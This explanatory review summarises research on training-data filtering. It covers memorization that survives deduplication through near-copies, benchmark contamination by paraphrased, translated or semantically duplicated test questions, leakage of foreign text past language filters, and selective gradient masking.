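| Text the filter deleted | Share of training tokens deleted (approximate) | Still completed, 350M model | Still completed, 1.6B model | Still completed, 2.8B model |
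|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact 50-token matches | 0.05% | 48% | 40% | 41% |
| Any 20-token overlap | 0.6% | 10% | 8% | 9% |
| Any 10-token overlap | 1.6% | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| Any 5-token overlap | 31% | 2% | 1% | 1% |

The 1.6-billion-parameter model still completed about 40% of the passages after their exact copies were deleted from its training data. Extending the deletion to 20-token overlaps removed only another 0.6% of the training text but lowered the completion rate to 8%, so much of the remaining completion came from near-copies. In terms of counterfactual influence, the exact filter removed S, and the stronger filters also removed much of R, the remaining text with the same content.

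Getting from 8% to 1% required deleting far more text. The strictest filter removed almost a third of the training set, because many five-token runs are ordinary phrases that occur in unrelated documents. Few developers would accept that loss to stop a model from reciting certain passages.

The 40% figure applies only to text that the first model had memorized, which is mostly text with many copies. The model would rarely have memorized a page that appeared only once on the web, so the figure does not mean that a model keeps 40% of whatever a filter removes.

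### Near-copies, counting and a list of presidents

One passage that survived the exact filter quoted the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, on the right to a speedy trial. Other pages in the training data quoted the same sentence with an ellipsis in the middle or with "state" in lower case, so neither version matched all 50 tokens. Many other survivors came from templates, such as citations for study guides and genealogy pages that asked where a family came from and changed only the surname.

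The survivors became more predictable as the filters became stricter. Some came from pages about slide presentations, where the text repeats the title in the prompt. After the 5-token filter, typical survivors were the ten times table, the letters of the alphabet in order and a heading printed several times in a row. A model can continue these without having trained on the page they came from.

Liu and colleagues found no case of what they call creative generalization, in which a model produces a deleted passage with neither similar training text nor a recognisable pattern to go on. They took six passages that models still produced after deletion, two from each of the three weaker filters, and searched the training data for passages within 20 token edits. This computationally intensive search found near-copies of all six.

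They also used three indicators of whether a survivor followed a pattern. They tested whether GPT-2 XL could complete it, whether a model trained on a separate part of FineWeb-Edu could complete it, and whether Gemini 1.5 Pro judged that it followed a pattern. All three indicators rose as the filter became stricter. The researchers acknowledge that none of them is conclusive. For example, the separate training data could also contain near-copies.

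At least one example that survived the strictest filter was a list of American presidents with their terms of office, which the model continued from John Adams to Thomas Jefferson and beyond. The model could predict the numbering from the pattern, but it presumably learned the names and dates from pages that stated the same facts in other words. This is not creative generalization, but it shows that a model can still learn a widely known fact after matching text is deleted.

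The researchers also showed that a model can be deliberately made to reproduce a text by training it on altered fragments. After brief fine-tuning on versions of a passage with about half the tokens replaced at random, even a 500-million-parameter model completed the original.

### A replication on a larger dataset

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the exact-match experiment with more training data. They ran ten experiments in a single training run so that each didn't need its own. They retrained OLMo-2-1B, an earlier Allen Institute model with about 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens. Together, the ten experiments changed 1.8% of the data.

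For the memorization experiment, the researchers looked for documents that the original model could continue exactly for 25 tokens after a 25-token prompt. They chose 1,000 of these passages and, wherever a training sequence contained one, replaced the whole sequence with other text. They also searched the material for the other nine experiments to make sure it did not reintroduce any of the passages.

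The retrained model still completed 74.4% of the passages according to the main text, though an appendix gives the share only as above 60%. Either figure is well above the 40% that Liu and colleagues found. Bordt and Pawelczyk do not test why, but the kind of text may explain part of the difference. Many of the memorized passages in their data were software licences. Programmers copy these into huge numbers of files, changing the year and name, so deleting one exact version leaves all the others.

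Their results also suggest that deletion may not explain every passage the retrained models failed to complete. They tested the original model on the same 1,000 passages throughout its training. It did best at the checkpoint they had used to choose the passages and worse at others, although nobody had removed anything from its data. A model that completes a passage at one checkpoint may fail to do so at a later one, or after another training run. These experiments may therefore overstate the effect of deletion.

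### How much an altered copy contributes

The retraining experiments show that near-copies can preserve a passage, but not how much each one contributes. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) measured this by planting altered copies. They were studying copyright traps, invented passages that an author hides in a text to find out later whether a model trained on it. Deduplication easily removes exact copies of a trap, so the researchers tested whether slightly different copies would work as well.

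They generated 100 trap passages of 100 tokens each and put each one into a different public-domain book, along with nine altered versions in which they had replaced some tokens. They then fine-tuned CroissantLLM, a French-English model with 1.3 billion parameters, for one pass through the books.

To detect memorization, they compared how well this model predicted each passage with how well another model did, which corrects for passages that are easy to predict. They did the same for 100 similar passages they had not planted. The resulting AUC score is the probability that a randomly chosen planted passage shows stronger signs of memorization than a randomly chosen unplanted one. A score of 0.5 means the test does no better than chance, and 1 means it always separates the two groups.

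| What the book contained | Detection score (AUC) |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| One exact copy, nine with 4 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| One exact copy, nine with 8 replaced | 0.84 |
| One exact copy, nine with 16 replaced | 0.78 |
| One exact copy, nine with 32 replaced | 0.68 |
| One exact copy only | 0.59 |

With four replacements, the score was close to the score for exact copies. Even with about a third of the tokens replaced, it stayed clearly above 0.59, the score for a single copy, so the altered copies contributed to memorization. The researchers call this effect mosaic memory because the model builds the passage from overlapping pieces.

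They also showed how easily such copies could evade deduplication. When they spread the four replacements evenly, the longest run that any two versions shared averaged 41 tokens, below the usual 50-token threshold for deduplication, but the detection score was still 0.86.

In a later and larger study, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, repeated the experiment with four other models of between one and three billion parameters. They expressed the value of an altered copy as a fraction of an exact one:

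ρ = number of exact copies that would give the same AUC / number of altered copies

A ρ of 1 means that an altered copy contributes as much to memorization as an exact one. With 10 of 100 tokens replaced, ρ was between 0.60 and 0.65, so two such copies contributed more than one exact copy. With half the tokens replaced, ρ was between 0.13 and 0.19.

Inserting extra tokens reduced memorization less than replacing tokens did. When the researchers cut a passage into 20-token pieces and put one random token between them, ρ was 0.83. When they scattered the same pieces across the training data, ρ fell to 0.48. This suggests that the model learned to connect the pieces across the inserted tokens, as well as learning each piece separately.

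Paraphrases contributed much less to memorization. In a test using GPT-Neo, the researchers had three language models rewrite the passages, then measured how much of the wording survived and how much each rewritten version contributed.

| Model that wrote the paraphrases | Average number of four-token runs kept from the original | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 | 0.13 |
| Mistral 7B | 16 | 0.21 |
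| GPT-4o | 29 | 0.34 |

The GPT-4o versions kept the most wording and contributed the most to memorization, but they contributed less than copies in which the researchers had replaced 15 tokens at random (ρ = 0.43), often destroying the meaning. With 10 tokens replaced, choosing replacements that fitted the context instead of random ones raised ρ only modestly, from 0.54 to 0.65. Memorization of a passage depended mainly on how many of its tokens recurred in the same order, rather than on whether another text had the same meaning.

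The researchers note that this balance might differ in larger models trained from scratch. They used small models that had already finished pretraining and added the passages in a further round of training.

### Near-copies in deduplicated collections

The number of near-copies in real training data determines how much these effects matter in practice. The 2026 study counted them in SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token dataset. Its creators had already removed documents whose n-gram similarity to another document was above 0.8, which cut the original collection roughly in half.

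The researchers chose 100 passages that each still occurred word for word about 1,000 times. They then searched for versions within a given edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one passage into another. Each passage was 100 tokens long, so an edit distance of 10 means that about a tenth of it changed. To limit the computation, they searched 5% of the collection and scaled up the results.

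On average, each passage had about 4,000 near-copies within 14 edits, in addition to its 1,000 exact copies. Judging by the experiments with planted passages, each of these near-copies contributes at least 0.6 times as much to memorization as an exact copy, so together they probably contribute more than the exact copies do. Within 50 edits, there were more than 20,000 near-copies. One source was a set of Wikipedia articles about French communes, which follow the same template and differ only in the name and a few details.

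These copies survived because the earlier deduplication compared whole documents, and two articles can share a paragraph while differing everywhere else. Exact-substring deduplication would have removed many of them, but not all. The researchers estimated that removing near-copies that shared a run of 50 tokens with the original passage would leave about 2,500 within 20 edits of it, and about 6,000 within 30. A 20-token threshold would catch more of the influential near-copies, but it would also delete useful text and leave gaps in many documents.

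The 100 passages are atypical. The researchers chose text with many exact copies, and they expected most other text to have few near-copies. But such passages are common enough to matter, since SlimPajama contains over 700,000 that occur at least 1,000 times.

The 2024 study found near-copies in the Pile too. Among passages that occurred between 32 and 1,024 times, nearly 30% had at least one near-copy with no more than four of 100 tokens changed. A tenth of the passages had more of these near-copies than exact copies. The true numbers are probably higher, since the researchers searched only among passages that occurred at least twice. In studies that relate memorization to the number of exact copies, such as the one by Carlini and colleagues, part of the effect attributed to exact copies may therefore come from near-copies.

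### From reciting a passage to using its content

A model that fails to complete a passage may still have learned something from it. Carlini and colleagues found that a GPT-Neo model with six billion parameters completed 33% of test passages when prompted with the preceding 50 tokens, and 65% when prompted with 450. Liu and colleagues used 25-token prompts, so longer prompts might have recovered some of the passages that seemed to disappear after deletion. Tests based on the model's probabilities can also detect passages that the model never recites.

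A successful completion does not prove that the model trained on that exact passage either. Liu and colleagues retrained models without certain passages, and the models still produced many of them. This matters for machine unlearning, the attempt to remove the influence of particular data from a finished model. Researchers usually judge unlearning methods against a model retrained without the data, which they treat as free of its influence. Liu and colleagues conclude that developers cannot rely on removing a text from the training data to stop a model from producing it.

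The tests provide the least evidence about which facts a model has learned. In the mosaic memory experiments, a paraphrase added little to the model's familiarity with the original wording. But the experiments did not measure whether the model had learned any facts from the paraphrase, and a paraphrase can teach the same facts as the original.

Another of the ten experiments by Bordt and Pawelczyk shows that a model can learn facts from paraphrases. They took four texts about invented people and events, such as a government on Mars, and had GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase each one 10,000 times. Every 1,000 training steps, a program tested how well the model knew the facts and adjusted the number of paraphrases it added to keep that knowledge growing at a set rate. The paraphrases made up 0.012% of the training data. After training, the model correctly answered 25% of the questions about these texts,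 which were so specific that a model without this training would be very unlikely to answer them.

This took about 26 million tokens of paraphrases for four short texts, so it is weak evidence of what a model would learn from one or two paraphrases. But it shows that a model can know what a text says without remembering its wording. A filter that removed every near-copy of a dangerous document could stop a model from reciting it, yet leave the model able to answer questions about its content.

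## Contamination audits: paraphrased test questions in decontaminated data

Benchmarks are a good way to check whether a text's content remains in training data after its exact wording is removed. Developers know which texts to remove, because the test questions are in a published file. Any remaining influence should also be measurable, since a model that has learned from the questions scores higher than it otherwise would. Developers who filter out dangerous biology have no complete list of the texts to remove and no such direct measure of what the filter missed.

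### How n-gram decontamination works

*MixtureVitae* (2025), which documents an open pretraining dataset, describes a typical procedure:

1. Convert the test questions to lower case, split them into tokens and drop very common words.
2. List every run of 13 tokens, leaving out boilerplate such as exam instructions.
3. Drop any run that also occurs in the benchmark's own training questions, so that the list contains only runs specific to the test.
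4. Scan the training data for the runs that remain.

As in deduplication, searching for shorter runs of matching tokens catches more altered copies but also more unrelated text. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a search for runs of both 13 and 7 tokens that exempts phrases many exams share, such as lists of answer options. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) compares the methods that large developers have disclosed. Run lengths ranged from 10 tokens for DeepSeek-R1 to 20 for Claude Opus 4.5, while GPT-4's developers looked for shared strings of 50 characters.

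The same run length can cover very different amounts of text in different languages. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on an Arabic-centred model, uses runs of eight tokens, which cover about four Arabic words with the model's own tokenizer. With another tokenizer the paper examines, eight tokens would cover fewer than two words.

*K2-Horizon*, published in November 2026, shows current practice. Its program extends each matching run of text as far as possible and scores the overlap, giving rare runs more weight. The developers deleted every document that scored 0.85 or higher, a total of 88,625 in the datasets they had finished cleaning. MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, accounted for 85% of the matches. Nearly nine in ten matches scored at least 0.95, so they were almost exact copies. The search cannot find paraphrased or translated questions, so this result does not show that altered copies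 are rare.

A few developers also search by meaning. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), on a cybersecurity model, describes comparing embeddings after the n-gram search. This comparison was for post-training data, which is usually much smaller than pretraining data.

### Searching for copies and near-copies

In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search index for 46 terabytes of text and used it to look for questions from 24 benchmarks. They split each question into overlapping strings of 50 characters and counted it as contaminated if at least 80% of the strings occurred somewhere in the collection.

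Xu and colleagues found 28% of the MMLU questions they checked in DCLM-Baseline, along with 33% of those from the harder part of ARC and 40% of the passages from SQuAD, a reading test. In 83% of all the cases found there, the correct answer appeared with the question in the benchmark's own format. For most benchmarks, they found a larger share of the test items in DCLM-Baseline than in an unfiltered crawl from January 2025. They attribute this to DCLM-Baseline's larger size, the decade of web pages it covers and its selection for quality. A quality filter that favours educational pages may therefore increase the proportion of test questions in the data.

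Their search requires exact matches, including capitalization, so it can miss a question with small changes. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that also accepts words with similar meanings and allows for added or missing words. The researchers used it to search FineWeb-Edu for 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks. An exact search found 338 of them. The looser search found 36 more, and the researchers read these and confirmed that 29 were genuine matches.

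Eighteen of the 29 had small changes such as an extra comma. The other 11 were the same problem with different numbers. One question from MATH, a set of competition problems, gives the sum and difference of two numbers and asks for the larger. FineWeb-Edu contains the same problem with other numbers, followed by its solution.

This is a modest increase over exact search, but the method compares texts word by word and in order, so it cannot match "U.S." with "United States" and would miss a problem retold as a different story.

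Overlapping questions sometimes make little difference to the results. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares models trained on filtered text with models trained on a random selection. Leaving out 163 test questions that shared a 13-token run with FineWeb-Edu changed the filter's advantage only from 2.05 to 2.10 percentage points. The effect was much larger in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), where 175 of 450 logic questions shared such a run with the training data. Removing them changed models' scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points. The developers had drawn the test and the training data from the same pool of problems and had not checked that pool, because they assumed it was used only for testing.

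*Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation* (2026) tests removal more directly, although on a very small scale. The researchers studied a model that translates Egyptian hieroglyphs into German. Of its 50 test sentences, 16 fully overlapped with the training data. They removed every document that had supplied a test sentence, 28% of the training data, and retrained the model. Its score on the 16 sentences, which measures agreement with a reference translation from 0 to 100, fell only from 77.9 to 73.3. It scored 40.3 on sentences with little or no overlap. Ancient inscriptions repeat the same formulas, and the German translations of eight of the 16 sentences also occurred in the remaining documents.

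### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, showed that reworded test questions can get past decontamination. Models they trained on such questions matched GPT-4's scores on three benchmarks. They had rephrased the questions on purpose, whereas Spiesberger and colleagues looked for questions that had entered real training data by accident.

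Their definition of a semantic duplicate covers rewordings and any other training text with the same underlying logic or algorithm as a test item, so that learning to solve the training example is enough to solve the test item. For example, MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, asks for a Python function that calculates the volume of a sphere. Olmo 3's training data contains a one-line function in another programming language that does the same but shares almost no wording with the MBPP task.

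The researchers searched for duplicates as follows:

1. They took a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining and midtraining data and all the data used to turn the base model into an assistant, about 260 gigabytes of text in total.
2. They computed an embedding for each text and each test item, and ranked the texts by their similarity to each item.
3. From the most similar 0.1% of texts in each dataset, they took either the top 100 or a random 100 for each item.
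4. They asked Gemini 3 Flash whether each text was a duplicate, and had Gemini 3 Pro recheck the pairs it accepted.

They found duplicates for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming contests, and for every MBPP task. The CodeForces figure depends on how far down the ranking they looked, because the most similar text was a duplicate for only 28% of problems.

The researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand to measure the first judge's errors. It recognised at least 96% of pairs in which both texts posed the same task. When the training text posed a broader problem that included the test item, it missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs and 17% of the MBPP pairs. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs. The researchers consider their figures lower bounds because the judge missed more pairs than it wrongly accepted, and because they did not search most of the pretraining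 data.

The claim about every MBPP task is less certain. At an error rate of 5%, a task with 100 candidates and no real duplicate would get about five false matches, unless the second judge rejected them. However, about 40% of the MBPP candidates were judged to be duplicates, far more than such errors could explain, so most of the tasks very probably have real ones.

The researchers then applied published decontamination methods to the pairs they had found. The most effective was the method used for GPT-4, a search for shared 50-character strings, which removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. All the methods together removed 10.9% and 0.6%, respectively. The Allen Institute had already decontaminated part of the data, so some easily detected copies may have been removed before this test. But the rates were low mainly because few of the pairs had similar wording, as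 a classification of 2,350 of them shows.

| How the training text relates to the test item | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Almost the same wording | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Different programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Different human language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Opposite problem with the same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Broader problem that includes the test item | 8.0% | 22.6% |
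| Different problem solved by the same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

This also explains why Yoneda and colleagues found so few altered questions. Their search could detect some of the texts in the top two rows but few in the other rows.

The researchers found no duplicates of another benchmark, MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries that a model must solve by reasoning. But they found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test items from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. During reinforcement learning, the model practised on problems and received rewards for good answers. Its ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% in that stage, which the researchers think was probably due to the copies. The Allen Institute has since fixed the error.

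### How much duplicates raise test scores

Measuring the counterfactual influence of these duplicates would require retraining Olmo 3 without them. Spiesberger and colleagues instead split each benchmark in half and fine-tuned the finished 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on copies or duplicates of one half, with worked solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested the model on the original questions from both halves. The questions in the other half were "unseen", meaning the fine-tuning data contained no copies or duplicates of them.

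The table gives accuracy in per cent, with seen items before the slash and unseen items after it.

| Text used for fine-tuning | MuSR | MBPP | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 46.4 | 36.9 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 / 87.3 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 48.4 / 43.4 |
| Semantic duplicates | 85.8 / 86.2 | 55.1 / 53.6 | 39.2 / 36.2 |
| Similar texts that were not duplicates | 68.6 | 48.8 | 22.9 |

The MuSR duplicates in the table were new stories based on the same clues and logic as the originals. Training on them helped as much on unseen mysteries as on seen ones, so the model had learned how to solve this type of puzzle, not just individual answers. Some of the gain came from the quality of the worked solutions, because accuracy reached only about 82% when the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote them.

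On MBPP, exact copies mainly helped with the copied tasks, while duplicates helped about equally with both halves of the benchmark. On ZebraLogic, paraphrased puzzles made little difference, but puzzles that the researchers had also reordered and moved to a new subject, for example by changing colours to shapes, lowered accuracy by more than eight points.

Similar texts that were not duplicates gave no clear gain on any of the three benchmarks. The researchers conclude that a shared topic is not enough to raise scores. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the texts most similar to MuSR were not very similar and none was a puzzle of the same kind. A stronger control would have used newly generated mysteries with different logic. MBPP had much closer matches, but the difference between duplicates and similar texts on unseen tasks was only about five points, within the margin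 of error.

Another experiment used a more realistic number of duplicates. For a given MBPP task, about 40% of the most similar 0.1% of training texts were duplicates, or 4 in every 10,000 training texts. The researchers applied this rate to MuSR. They fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the training with 500 of those examples replaced by four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries. A third version used four exact copies of each mystery instead. The table shows accuracy on the other 125 mysteries after ten passes through the data.

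| Model | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Training on semantic duplicates raised accuracy on unseen mysteries by 10 to 11 points in all three models. Olmo 3 showed no difference after five passes, and the later gap arose partly because the model trained without duplicates got worse.

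The rate was realistic for each mystery but not for MuSR as a whole. Because the researchers duplicated 125 mysteries at once, 5% of the fine-tuning data was MuSR-style stories, whereas their search of Olmo 3's actual data had found none. The experiment shows that this much training on a type of puzzle raises scores on it, but not that Olmo 3's published MuSR score is too high.

The same duplicates could also have a different effect in pretraining, where they are mixed with trillions of other tokens, than in fine-tuning, where a model sees them late and repeatedly. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* describes models with up to 344 million parameters, pretrained on web text with known numbers of copies of the MATH test. Their scores rose because they memorized the test, not because they became better at mathematics in general. The experiment used exact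 copies and small models, so it doesn't settle what semantic duplicates do in pretraining. But some of the natural duplicates of MBPP and CodeForces were in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, so the experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues are relevant to at least that part of its training.

### Translated test questions

Translation removes nearly all shared wording, and developers now translate web text on a large scale. For *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated about 155 million English web pages into 36 languages, producing 4.8 trillion tokens of training text. If an English page contains a test question, its translations may contain it too, and a search for the English wording will miss them all.

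Idahl and colleagues checked the English pages for contamination by matching runs of 8 to 13 tokens, and flagged 34,969 pages, about one in 4,400. They trained two models with 0.6 billion parameters, one with the flagged pages and one without, and found no consistent difference on five English benchmarks. They considered the risk low, so they released the translated collection without removing the flagged pages.

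The experiment leaves some doubt about this. About two thirds of the matches came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that was not one of the five benchmarks. The models also trained on the English pages, so the comparison did not measure the effect of translated questions.

Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, fine-tuned four models on English training data, with and without Arabic translations of the MMLU test questions. They then gave the models the original English test.

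| Model | Without Arabic test questions | With all Arabic test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2% | 43.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3% | 58.1% |

A test for unusually confident predictions, a common sign of memorization, did no better than chance at detecting the contamination when run on the English questions. An auditor relying on it would have concluded that the models had never encountered the questions.

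Some of the improvement may have come from extra practice with multiple-choice questions. Gemma started below the 25% expected from random guessing, so it may simply have learned to answer in the right form. XQuAD is a reading test that supplies the passage containing the answer, so knowing a question in advance is less useful there. On this test, the Arabic versions helped some models and badly hurt Mistral.

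### Contamination or ordinary learning

Many of the semantic duplicates look like normal study material. One MBPP task asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its duplicate in Olmo 3's training data asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. The same method solves both if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, but a solver would still have to notice this.

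If only near-verbatim copies and paraphrases count as contamination, about a quarter of the classified CodeForces pairs and a fifth of the MBPP pairs qualify. Both shares are still well above what the decontamination methods removed.

Spiesberger and colleagues argue that the gains are shallow because they extend to other items in the same benchmark but mostly not to related benchmarks. Their comparison tests are too weak to establish this. For MuSR they used TrueDetective, another set of detective stories, on which Olmo 3 scored 28% before fine-tuning, compared with about 24% for guessing. The test was so hard for the model that a real improvement in reasoning might not have shown up. For ZebraLogic they used the harder part of ARC, which contains science questions rather than logic puzzles. They acknowledge both problems.

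MBPP offered the most suitable comparison, because HumanEval also asks for short Python programs. Fine-tuning on MBPP duplicates raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, while fine-tuning on exact copies lowered it to 49.2%. In this case, the duplicates seem to have taught the model something about programming that it could use elsewhere.

Learning from similar programs makes a model's MBPP score too high if the benchmark is meant to measure whether the model can solve unfamiliar problems, but it is legitimate if the aim is to test whether the model can write common short programs. The distinction doesn't matter to a developer who wants a model to lack a skill, because deleting the test questions leaves other texts that teach the model to answer them.

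## Experiments that vary how much text slips past a filter

To measure what a model learns from text that a filter misses, researchers take text they can identify with certainty and let a chosen share of it into the training data. Languages suit these experiments because it is easy, for example, for a program to recognise most Spanish text and for researchers to test whether a model knows Spanish.

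### Foreign text in English training data

In an early, accidental example, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about eight million web pages after deliberately removing pages that weren't in English. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) report their surprise that the model could still translate some French. They gave it a few example translations and scored its output with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the wording matches a reference translation. GPT-2 scored 11.5 from French into English and 5 from English into French. At the time, the best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5 from French into English. GPT-2's score into French was slightly worse than that of a method that translated word by word.

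A language detector found 10 megabytes of French in GPT-2's 40-gigabyte training dataset, or 0.025% of it. Researchers usually trained translation systems of this kind on about 500 times as much French. Some of this French came from English pages that quoted a French phrase and then explained it, such as a news report about a Canadian politician's deleted post. A filter that judges whole pages by their main language lets such pages through.

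Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, measured how much foreign text was in six English collections used for training. They ran a language classifier on every line of five collections and on a 14% sample of the largest, C4. Each collection contained between 300,000 and 406 million tokens in other languages, which was less than 1% of its text. C4 contained foreign text even though its creators had used a classifier to remove it. These counts are estimates, and when Blevins and Zettlemoyer read 200 of the flagged lines from a collection of stories, about a quarter were English.

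They then tested models trained on such data in more than 50 languages, on predicting text and labelling parts of speech. RoBERTa generally did better in languages more common in its training data. The rank correlation between its performance and the amount of text in each language was between 0.51 and 0.69, where 1 is a perfect match. Similarity to English was a weaker predictor. The correlation with the amount of text was also weaker for BERT and T5, probably because their tokenizers replaced many unfamiliar characters with a placeholder.

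A correlation does not prove that the leaked text caused the ability. Blevins and Zettlemoyer note that retraining on purely English text would settle the question, but they consider such a collection nearly impossible to produce at this scale.

### Why the kind of missed text matters

Later studies removed the foreign text they could detect and retrained the model. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, examined the training data of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They found over 30 million translated sentence pairs that nobody had included for that purpose. Removing the detected pairs lowered a one-billion-parameter version's score by 7.4 BLEU on translation into English from widely used languages, with no examples in the prompt. An eight-billion-parameter version lost only about 2 to 3 points in several tests, presumably because it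 was better at learning to translate from the text that remained.

In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) separated translations from other mixed-language text. They trained twelve 1.35-billion-parameter models on English combined with French, German or Spanish. About 2% of the documents contained two languages. Of these, 14% contained translations, such as rental listings in English and French. In another 72%, the text in the two languages was related but not translated. The rest mixed languages for no meaningful reason, such as an English page containing a French software notice.

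The table treats each version of the data as the output of a filter meant to remove mixed-language documents. BLEU is the average over both translation directions and all three language pairs.

| Mixed-language documents left in the data | Equivalent recall of the filter | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 22.3 |
| Only those with related text but no translation | 28% | 12.4 |
| Only translations | 86% | 20.2 |
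| None | 100% | 9.8 |

A filter's recall is a poor predictor of what a model will learn unless the missed text resembles the text the filter caught. For example, a filter with 86% recall would barely reduce the model's translation score if the text it missed consisted of translations, while one with 28% recall would nearly halve the score if it caught every translation.

Models trained without any detected mixed-language documents could still translate a little, and they did almost as well as the others on tests of reasoning and understanding across languages. They had also trained on large amounts of text in each language separately.

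### Removing Spanish with an imperfect filter

Shilov and colleagues controlled the filter's error rate directly. They took simple English children's stories and had Claude 3 Haiku translate them all into Spanish. The combined dataset had 1.2 billion tokens, 718 million of them Spanish. They wanted the model to learn English (the retain domain) but not Spanish (the forget domain). Because they knew the language of every story, they could simulate a filter with any recall.

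For each recall, the researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on the English stories plus the Spanish stories that the simulated filter had missed. They measured its loss on new Spanish stories, where a high loss means the model has learned little Spanish. A model can also get a very high loss just by giving Spanish words almost no probability, so they first adjusted how likely each model was to produce each token.

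The model's loss on Spanish dropped quickly when the filter missed even a small share of the Spanish stories. A filter with 99% recall would still let through about 7 million Spanish tokens. The setting probably made Spanish easy to learn, because children's stories use a small vocabulary and the missed stories were a random sample, unlike the text a real classifier misses.

### Selective gradient masking

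The main aim of the study was to test an alternative to filtering called selective gradient masking. The model trains on the Spanish text, but the method confines most of what it learns to a small part of the network, which the developer then deletes. It works as follows:

1. Reserve a small part of each layer for Spanish. Here this was one of 32 attention heads, which pass information between tokens, and 64 of 2,048 hidden units, which process each token separately.
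2. Divide the training text into three groups: stories labelled Spanish, stories confirmed as English, and unlabelled stories. The unlabelled group contains most of the English stories and any Spanish ones that the classifier missed.
3. For a story labelled Spanish, run the whole model and compute the gradients as usual. Then set the gradients of the unreserved weights in each layer to zero, so that the story cannot change them.
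4. For a story confirmed as English, switch off the reserved weights while the model makes its predictions. This trains the rest of the network to work without them.
5. For an unlabelled story, train normally and let all the weights change.
6. After training, set the reserved weights to zero.

In step 5, the missed Spanish stories mostly strengthen the reserved weights rather than the whole network, because the labelled stories have already made those weights useful for Spanish by the time the model trains on many of the missed ones. Earlier researchers called this effect absorption.

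To check this, Shilov and colleagues took a model trained with perfect labels and measured how much unlabelled stories would change each part. Spanish stories changed the reserved weights much more than English stories did, but they changed the other weights only slightly less. The size of the changes therefore doesn't fully explain why the method works, and the researchers suggest that the direction of the changes matters too.

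With 1% of the Spanish stories unlabelled, the finished model had almost as high a Spanish loss as a model trained with a perfect filter. The method made the model somewhat worse at English. Its final English loss was about what a model trained with the 99% filter had reached 80% of the way through training.

### Measuring leakage

To express how much the missed text teaches a model, the researchers defined a measure they call leakage:

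leakage = equivalent tokens / missed tokens

The equivalent tokens are the amount of Spanish that would give an ordinary model the same Spanish loss as the masked model. To find this number, the researchers trained ordinary models on all the English stories and increasing amounts of Spanish. They plotted the Spanish loss against the amount of Spanish, then read off the amount at which the curve reached the masked model's loss.

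In one run, the classifier missed 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After the researchers deleted the reserved weights, the model's Spanish loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage, the ratio of the second token count to the first, was therefore about 0.007. Since 965,000 tokens are 0.13% of the Spanish text, a plain filter would have had to catch the other 99.87% to do as well.

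Plain filtering always has a leakage of 1, because the model trains normally on every token the filter misses. It may still learn less than it would without a filter. A model may also learn a lot despite low leakage, since models usually learn far more from the first million tokens of a language than from a later million.

In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when the classifier missed up to 40% of the Spanish text. Leakage was higher in smaller models, down to 8 million parameters. The researchers see this trend as encouraging for large models, but their largest model here was tiny by commercial standards.

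The experiments also varied how often the classifier wrongly labelled English stories as Spanish. Masking left the model with less knowledge of Spanish than filtering did at most error rates, especially when recall was between 40% and 80%. Filtering matched masking only at perfect recall. In most of these settings, masking also made the model worse at English.

### Biology in Wikipedia

The next test used the errors of a real classifier. Shilov and colleagues trained 254-million-parameter models on 3.7 billion tokens from English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's own topic classifier gave each article one label. Articles labelled biology made up 3.7% of the tokens, but some articles with other labels, including many about diseases, also contained biology.

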